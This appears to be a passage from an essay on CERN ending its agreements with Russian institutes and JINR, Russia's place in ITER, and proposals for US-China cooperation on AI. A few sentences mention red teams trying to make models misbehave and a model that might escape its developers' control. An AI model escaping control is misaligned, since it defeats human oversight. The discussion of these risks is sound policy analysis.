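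Published figures for the people affected differ, largely because they refer to different dates and groups. The figure of 1,000 dates from before the invasion and includes JINR. In mid-2024 Swissinfo counted over 400 researchers who would be affected when the Russian agreement ended. By the end of November 2024, about 90 had found positions in Europe or the United States and could stay. CERN gave priority to people essential to the machines and to a few dozen who could not or would not go back to Russia, some of whom had signed statements against the government.

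CERN excluded scientists based on their institute rather than their nationality. When it announced the decision, CERN (2023) stated that relations would continue with Russian and Belarusian scientists who worked for institutes elsewhere. Those who stayed with Russian institutes lost the right to use or visit the laboratory. *CERN Status and News* (Mnich, 2024) lists the arrangements for them, including a year of continued authorship on papers, which anyone leaving an experiment typically gets. About 100 doctoral students had to leave. Selected students and their supervisors kept a computer account for a year, with extensions possible, so that the students could finish their theses.

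Younger people who had not yet reached CERN lost the most, and lost it earlier, because the ban on newcomers dates from March 2022. Fedor Ratnikov, who works on the LHCb experiment, said in T-invariant's *Political particle accelerator* (2024) that it felt as though a third of young people had left high-energy physics. He called this impression subjective, but nobody seems to have published a proper count.

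Some of the physicists who stayed in Russia have turned to China, according to *Banished from world's biggest physics lab, Russian scientists look inward*, published in Science magazine in February 2025. The article also reports that trade sanctions had made scientific equipment harder to buy. Some scientists found ways to keep their links with CERN and other Western institutions, but Russian officials pressed them to cut those links, according to a blog summary of the article, *Banished from CERN, Russian physicists regroup and look to China for collaboration!*. Not all of the shift can be attributed to CERN. Semafor's *CERN to expel hundreds of Russian scientists* reported in September 2024, two months before the agreement ended, that China had already become Russia's biggest scientific partner across all fields.

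### The argument over open channels

Hannes Jung, a German particle physicist on the CMS experiment, helped found the Science4Peace forum in spring 2022 to oppose such restrictions. Jung (2024), in *Science needs cooperation, not exclusion*, condemns the invasion but argues that scientific contact is most useful during a crisis. As a student at CERN in the early 1980s, he could talk openly with people from the Soviet Union and East Germany. By 2024 he was hearing of students who were afraid to discuss politics with colleagues, and of summer schools that rejected applicants because of where they were born and had studied. He concludes that, after two years, sanctions on science do not appear to be helping to stop the war.

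That last test is too strict, since decades of cooperation did not prevent the war either. Jung's argument about the students is stronger, because most of them had no say in the war and the restrictions affected them first.

Gerson Sher worked for half a century on American scientific cooperation with the Soviet Union and its successor states, much of it at the US National Science Foundation, and is sympathetic to Jung's ideals. He told Physics Today that he believes passionately in cooperation as a tool of diplomacy. But he considers the war in Ukraine "a hot war", unlike the Cold War, and expects relations to resume when it ends. He would also boycott JINR if Putin is discussing with its scientists how they can contribute to the war effort.

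In *On CERN and Russia*, a letter to Physics Today, Rindler-Daller (2025) pointed out that the Cold War included hot wars too. She asked why CERN had not broken with the United States over Vietnam or Iraq, and also cited the Soviet intervention in Afghanistan. CERN's work at Serpukhov had also continued after the invasion of Czechoslovakia. Sher's distinction does not explain this record very well. The Council's resolutions suggest more specific differences. Ukraine had been an associate member since 2016 and its scientists worked in many of the experiments, while Czechoslovakia had no formal tie to CERN in 1968. Russian institutes had publicly endorsed the invasion of Ukraine, and every member government had just voted to deplore it. These facts make the different outcome easier to understand, but they do not answer the charge of inconsistency.

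### Dubna's missile and drone makers

Tetiana Hryn'ova, a Ukrainian-born physicist at the French research agency CNRS, makes the most detailed case for ending the JINR agreement. She works on ATLAS, another of the LHC's large detectors, and emailed CERN colleagues about Putin's visit days before the June 2024 vote. *Scientific Research as a Weapon in Russia's Hybrid War in Europe* (Hryn'ova, 2026) draws on JINR's research plans, local histories and a database of sanctions.

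She starts with the town of Dubna. JINR is on the right bank of the Volga. On the left bank are the Raduga design bureau and the factory that makes its cruise missiles. These include the Kh-101, the type that hit Kyiv's Okhmatdyt children's hospital in July 2024. The drone maker Kronstadt has a plant next to the factory. JINR, Raduga and the missile factory have belonged to a board of the town's main employers since the early 1990s, and in 2021 JINR and Raduga launched a joint housing project.

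She also documents JINR's ties to Dubna's university, which opened in 1994 on JINR's initiative and where JINR scientists teach. As of 2009, about 30 per cent of its graduates went to JINR each year, 10 per cent to Raduga, and some to other local firms with military customers. A course that trains 30 engineers a year for the drone plant began in 2023.

JINR also takes part in joint projects. A brochure from 2023 describes a drone powered by hydrogen fuel cells, which JINR was developing with a company in the Sistema group, and a radiation detector for a firm connected to the arms conglomerate Rostec. By Hryn'ova's count, at least 80 of JINR's 212 Russian partners are under sanctions. Ukraine has sanctioned 71 of them, the United States 35 and the EU 20, with some on several lists.

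Readers can check most of this in public documents, and it is strong evidence that JINR is closely tied to the local arms industry. The evidence that access to CERN helps that industry is weaker. The most direct link in the paper is a JINR report from 2014 on electronics that select which particle collisions to record. JINR tested the modules at CERN and also on Raduga's test stands, "under the supervision of a military representative". It is troubling that a particle physics project used a missile maker's facilities, but Hryn'ova traces no case of CERN technology going into a missile. The graduate figures are 17 years old. Sistema publicly gave up its stake in Kronstadt in 2022, which weakens the link between the hydrogen drone and the military ones. Hryn'ova also says JINR's cooperation made rapid improvements in missiles and bombs possible, which is more than her examples show.

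Hryn'ova has proved her case if close ties to weapons makers are enough reason for CERN to end an agreement, but not if CERN should do so only when a partner passes its technology to the military. Ending the agreement also carries a risk. Sasha Glazov, a physicist in Hamburg who comes from Dubna, told Physics Today that young Russians without access to the LHC may use their skills for the military instead.

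JINR has not answered her in detail. Its spokesperson told Physics World that nobody from the administration could comment (*Joint Institute for Nuclear Research 'deeply embedded' in Russia's military efforts*). The closest it has come to a reply is a statement from March 2022, before the paper, in which its member governments' representatives affirmed their full commitment to the institute's charter, which permits only peaceful use of its results (JINR, 2022). Marsollier responded to similar criticism in 2024 by saying that CERN does only peaceful research and that relations with Dubna were now symbolic.

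The agreement with JINR, the institute in Dubna, is more than symbolic. On 29 November 2025, CERN's database listed 244 JINR researchers and family members with access to the site, and another 80 people with access only to its computers. In 2026 Physics World reported a total of 321 scientists. Since CERN admits nobody new from JINR, the group should shrink as people retire or move. Ukraine sanctioned JINR in August 2025, but the CERN Council's decision of June 2024 still governs the relationship. If the notice period is again six months, the next deadline for stopping automatic renewal is in July 2029. CERN now has 25 member states, so ending the agreement would take 17 votes.

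### Why Russia is still in ITER

CERN could end its cooperation by letting a contract expire, but ITER, an experimental fusion reactor under construction in southern France, has kept Russia as a full partner. Its seven members (China, the European Union, India, Japan, South Korea, Russia and the United States) all signed the agreement that created it. Anatoly Krasilnikov, who runs Russia's part of the project, told the state news agency TASS that the agreement makes no provision for expelling a partner, and that a member who leaves must still deliver everything it promised. He has an interest in that reading, but the US government faced much the same obstacle. Ambrose reported for the American Physical Society that when the White House wound down research ties with Russia in June 2022, it lacked the authority to cut Russia out of ITER because Russia was a founding member.

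Membership rights are only part of the explanation. Russia is also a shareholder in FAIR, an accelerator project in Germany, through the state nuclear company Rosatom. FAIR says independent lawyers found no legal grounds to exclude the Russian shareholder. Russia kept its share, but the project cancelled its Russian contracts under EU sanctions and is buying most of the replacement parts in Europe.

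ITER would find it harder than CERN did to end cooperation with Russia. ITER puts Russia's share of construction costs at 9.1 per cent, and members deliver about nine-tenths of their contributions as components instead of cash. Euronews' *The Russian exception* (2026) describes a dilemma for Brussels, which wants fusion as a strategic technology but still relies on Russian expertise to develop it. European Pravda's *The unpeaceful atom* (2026), a Ukrainian commentary, cites CERN as proof that Europe can make difficult decisions and argues that Russia's place in ITER should at least be open to political debate.

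ITER has meanwhile strengthened its ties with Russia. In St Petersburg on 4 June 2026, its director-general signed an agreement with the Kurchatov Institute on joint research and training young scientists, according to ITER (2026). Kovalchuk, who had called the break with CERN a gift, signed for the institute.

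## What do AI commentators conclude about cooperation between the United States and China?

People who write about AI cooperation have paid little attention to CERN's break with Russia. Of the works below, only *We Need Scientific Brainstorming about Shared Global Dangers* discusses it. This Scientific American opinion article, by an American scientist who worked on arms control with Mikhail Gorbachev's advisers, came out after the CERN Council decided to end the Russian agreement but before the agreement expired. It mentions AI only in passing. Chatham House, a London think tank that has assessed the idea of a CERN for AI, mentions the 2022 suspension of Russia's observer status but not the terminations.

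### Shared laboratories can work between rivals

The policy researchers Lynn and Salzman (2024) make the most hopeful use of CERN's record. In *New CERNs for a fractured world*, they argue that rising nationalism, climate change, disease and AI all call for more organisations like it. They point out that most countries have sent scientists to CERN's projects, and they credit its rules, under which the laboratory does no military work, scientists make most decisions about projects, and everyone shares the intellectual property.

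They name AI only once and mention neither China nor the break with Russia, although the Council had voted for the break a month earlier. That vote weakens their claim that CERN keeps its decisions separate from national interests. The claim may hold for the choice of experiments, but government delegates decide which countries can take part. SESAME, a research centre in Jordan that follows CERN's model and has had both Israel and Iran as members, is a better example for their case, but they mention it only briefly.

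The Scientific American article gives a different reason for valuing contact. Two of Gorbachev's advisers, Evgeny Velikhov and Roald Sagdeev, were fusion scientists who had worked with foreign colleagues for decades. In the 1980s they discussed steps to end the nuclear arms race with American scientists. This is better evidence of a political effect than anything from Serpukhov, but these discussions were directly about weapons policy. Chinese nuclear physicists joined similar discussions from 1988, through a seminar in Beijing every two years. Under Xi Jinping, the participants meet only online.

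### Build one leading laboratory together

In *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* (2025), philosopher Simon Goldstein and law professor Peter Salib go much further than this and want the two governments to set up the best AI laboratory in the world together. They base their argument on the nuclear arms race and don't mention CERN.

Goldstein and Salib start from the danger of racing. If one country is about to gain a decisive military advantage from AI, the other has a reason to attack before that happens. Disarmament is the obvious alternative, and the United States and Russia limited their nuclear weapons in the New START treaty. But a country that gives up advanced AI also loses what it could do for medicine, science and the economy, whereas one that builds fewer missiles can spend the money on something more useful. Goldstein and Salib therefore look for a way to let both countries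 have advanced AI at the same time.

A trained model is computer code, and copying it costs almost nothing. Whichever country is ahead could therefore let the other catch up at once by giving it a copy, leaving no lead to fight over. But the other country might not trust the offer, because a government could hand over an inferior model and keep a better one secret. Goldstein and Salib propose a joint laboratory that stays ahead of all others. As long as it does, each country can be confident of having the best model.

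The laboratory would merge two leading companies, such as OpenAI and DeepSeek, and recruit the best researchers from both countries. The researchers would inevitably pick up each other's ideas, which Goldstein and Salib consider an advantage. Both governments would put their AI investment into the project. The staff would train one base model and adapt it into an American and a Chinese version. The two countries would split the computing power for running the models roughly equally, since a model is of little use to a country that can run only a few copies.

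The weak point is the requirement that the laboratory stay ahead. A government could learn from the joint work and use it in a secret project, which brings back the credibility problem. Goldstein and Salib could reply that a secret project would struggle without the best researchers and most of the computing power. But both governments would then have to commit nearly everything to the joint laboratory, and in the 1970s governments would not even share control of a world accelerator. An equal split would also require more of the United States than of China. US companies control about 70 per cent of the world's AI computing power and Chinese companies about 10 per cent, according to an article in Foreign Affairs.

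In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, Miles Brundage, formerly of OpenAI, proposes a civilian project that would start with allies. Countries and companies would join gradually, each committing more computing power as the others do. They would first build secure chips and data centres, then work on safety, then develop AI well beyond human level, and finally spread the benefits worldwide. Brundage takes the name and the idea of pooling resources from CERN, but does not draw on its history with the Soviet Union or Russia.

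Brundage wants the United States to lead, with its closest intelligence allies and the main suppliers of chip technology involved early. He writes that the China question "can't be postponed for too long" because of China's strength in AI and Taiwan's importance for chips. He thinks there is a serious possibility that both powers will take part if the work on security goes well. Until China joins, he would keep some of the project's methods from leaking and rely on the project's larger pool of talent to stay ahead. Chinese leaders could reasonably see this as an American alliance that invites them in once it has won. Brundage admits he has not solved the problem. In *America First Meets Safety First*, Brundage and Werner (2025) addressed it more directly, urging Donald Trump to strike an "AI deal" with China.

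### CERN is the wrong model

Some AI safety advocates want to drop the comparison with CERN. They argue that AI safety needs enforcement more than research. They think a joint laboratory would help most if the leading companies paused and merged into it, but they consider this unrealistic. They think governments are more likely to fund a new European laboratory that trails those companies by two or three generations of models. They would prefer a treaty with "red lines", or limits that no developer may cross, followed by an inspectorate modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities and sets safety standards.

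This argument rests on arms control and environmental treaties, and its history is partly wrong. Its supporters say that treaties normally come before institutions and cite the IAEA, but the IAEA was founded in 1957, and states did not sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty until 1968. The point about enforcement is stronger, because a laboratory has no power over companies that stay outside it. But an inspectorate would need permission from both Washington and Beijing, and Trump rejected global AI regulation in November 2026, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

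The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, sets out a detailed plan for a European version in *Building CERN for AI*. The institution would cost €30 to €35 billion in its first three years. Its founders would be EU and other European Economic Area states, plus Britain, Switzerland and Canada, but not the United States. Other countries could become partial members with access to less sensitive work, and outside universities and businesses could join particular programmes under strict security rules. CFG worries about sensitive technology reaching "geopolitical competitors" and suggests that members might have to meet standards on democracy and human rights, so China would have little chance of full membership.

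CFG borrows CERN's tiers of membership but takes most of its research structure from ARPA, the American defence research agency. It also wants clear rules for suspending and expelling members. Chatham House's analysts likewise regard CERN's suspension of Russia as a strength, because it gave the organisation some protection against the actions of one state. The power to suspend members is an advantage for a group of allies, but a rival government deciding whether to join might see it as a reason to stay out.

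### Cooperate only in selected areas

Several writers think the subject of joint research matters more than the institution. In *Finding Safe Zones for Science* (Issues in Science and Technology, autumn 2021), Karplus, Morgan and Victor sort research by how much both countries gain from working together and how likely the work is to cause political trouble. Radio astronomy and neutrino physics offer large gains at low risk. They write that AI and cybersecurity now "stoke adversity" because of their uses in weapons and espionage. A field can also become riskier, as when basic quantum physics leads to new kinds of encryption.

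For work that is valuable but risky, they recommend ensuring that powerful groups in each country benefit from it. Their example is carbon capture research, in which American and Chinese teams ran joint projects when relations were good and coordinated separate projects when relations were bad. The programme survived Trump's first term, but the governments did not renew it after 2020. The three authors draw on American experience with Soviet and Japanese science and do not discuss CERN.

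Other writers have looked for safer and riskier areas of cooperation within AI. In *America and China Can Make AI Safer* (Foreign Affairs, 2026), Knight and Singer propose that the two countries share how they look for dangers but not what they find. For example, they could discuss how to organise red teams, groups that try to make a model misbehave, without revealing which tricks work. They could also compare content filters, which sit outside the model, but would exclude anything that requires access to a model's inner workings. There is a precedent from the Cold War, when American scientists shared with the Soviet Union technology for preventing the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

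This is probably the most practical of the proposals, but it will be hard to keep methods separate from findings. A good method for getting dangerous answers out of a model would also help anyone who wants those answers. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall et al., 2025) compares the risks of cooperation in four areas and warns of a related problem, that tests of whether a model can help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons could leak national security information to the partner. It too relies on the wider history of rivals cooperating on strategic technologies.

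The economist Stephen Roach is more ambitious. In *From Russia With Love*, he wants American and Chinese scientists to share large projects in AI, quantum computing and fusion. His model is the International Space Station, which the United States and Russia have kept running together despite Russia's invasions of Ukraine in 2014 and 2022. He attributes this to mutual dependence. Russia supplies the thrusters, the United States supplies the solar power, and for most of the 2010s American astronauts travelled on Russian rockets.

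The space station is good evidence that cooperation can outlast a political break, and Russia's continued place in ITER supports this. But it would be difficult to make partners in an AI project depend on each other in the same way, because half a space station is useless, whereas either partner could copy a jointly built model and run it alone. Goldstein and Salib rely on this property of AI models. The United States has also not offered China the arrangement it has with Russia. Karplus, Morgan and Victor point out that Congress banned space cooperation with China early on, and that this is partly why the world now has parallel programmes for space stations and lunar bases.

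### Official relations in late 2026

The main science agreement between the United States and China does not cover AI. Deng Xiaoping and Jimmy Carter signed it in 1979, and in December 2024 the governments extended a weaker version for five years. According to Roach, it now covers only work between governments and excludes universities, private companies and emerging technologies.

The first official talks on AI, in Geneva in May 2024, failed. Knight and Singer say this was because Washington sent technical experts while Beijing sent diplomats who were more concerned with foreign policy and chip controls. *Sino-US cooperation on AI on the table* (Zhu, 2026), published in the state newspaper China Daily, reports that the governments agreed to try again after Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. In September, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed an alert system for AI incidents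 to Chinese officials in New York. Chip controls stayed off the agenda, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026).

China's commerce ministry described the September talks as the first AI dialogue within the two countries' trade consultations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Days later, during Xi's state visit to Washington, the two sides agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and hold another round of talks in November (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue*, 2026). As of 17 November, that round had not yet taken place. Public statements did not explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

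Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for more coordination on AI's security risks and said that AI must always remain under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Bessent said the two leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. In the interview quoted in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he first applied the agreement to "any military decisions" and later only to major operations. The narrower version would not rule out autonomous weapons in smaller attacks.

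Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened controls on advanced AI chips, including those in overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. In the interview reported by AsiaOne, Bessent said this remote access had been curtailed, and that the most advanced chip China could buy under licence was still Nvidia's second-tier H200. He also said American laboratories must keep their lead because that lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, so he supported both talks and competition.

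Some Chinese academics want the talks to cover more than security. A text from Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) describes unemployment caused by automation as a shared problem on which China and the United States could lead a dialogue. This subject is safer than model testing because neither government would have to reveal how its companies' systems work.

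### How well does the comparison with Serpukhov fit?

Most of these writers don't discuss CERN's work at Serpukhov with IHEP, the Soviet national laboratory, though it is the part of CERN's history that most resembles the American and Chinese situation. That work differs from cooperation on AI in five important ways.

The most obvious difference between AI and particle physics is military value. Particle physics had little direct military use, and CERN publishes its results. Leading AI models are useful to armed forces, and developers keep many of their methods secret. Brundage calls military use one of the hardest parts of his plan and is unsure whether to exclude it. Still, rivals have cooperated on far more dangerous things than accelerators, as in the Cold War exchange on preventing unauthorised nuclear use. In the 1990s, American and Russian weapons laboratories also worked together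 to secure nuclear materials, according to the Scientific American article. Both efforts were narrow, and the second came when the two governments were on good terms, so they are better precedents for particular safety measures than for a joint laboratory.

In 1967 each side also had something the other lacked. IHEP had the highest beam energy in the world, and CERN had equipment that IHEP wanted. Today the United States and China can each train models in their own data centres. China would gain from access to American computing power, and although it is hard to see what hardware it could offer in return, it could offer information. If a Chinese model causes serious harm or escapes its developers' control, people in China will probably know first, just as people in the United States will probably know first about an American model. The planned incident channel is meant for sharing this kind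 of information and doesn't require a shared machine.

At Serpukhov, officials could commit both laboratories by signing a contract because governments funded the laboratories. Private companies develop most of the leading AI models, and Chatham House warns that a joint institute would depend on these companies for access to systems they want to keep to themselves. But governments can make companies share safety information, as they do in aerospace. Knight and Singer also mention that Boeing and Airbus compete under common safety standards. Those two companies come from allied economies, however, so their example is weak evidence of what rivals would accept.

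CERN's work at Serpukhov included teaching Soviet engineers, whereas American chip controls are meant to slow China's progress. Goldstein and Salib welcome leaks between the two countries, but the American government is trying to prevent them. This may be the most serious of the five differences. CoCom restricted know-how as well as goods, but governments could make exceptions, and CERN's equipment got through under them. American officials could make similar exceptions for safety research while keeping the chip controls, which is roughly how they have handled the talks since September.

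Soviet physicists worked with CERN, a Swiss-based organisation that the United States had never joined, but talks between Washington and Beijing have no such host. In their Foreign Affairs article, Knight and Singer suggest that Britain could discuss risks with each side separately, using the expertise of its AI Security Institute. Britain is a close American ally, though, so Beijing might prefer another intermediary.

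American and Chinese institutes have long belonged to ATLAS and CMS, the largest LHC experiments at CERN, where they share detectors and data and publish jointly. Each country has its own agreement with CERN, so they did not have to negotiate one with each other. Their collaboration shows that scientists from rival powers can work in the same organisation for years while their governments compete. It is weaker evidence about AI, because particle physics is one of the fields that Karplus, Morgan and Victor consider unlikely to cause political trouble, and neither government has much to lose if the other learns from the data.
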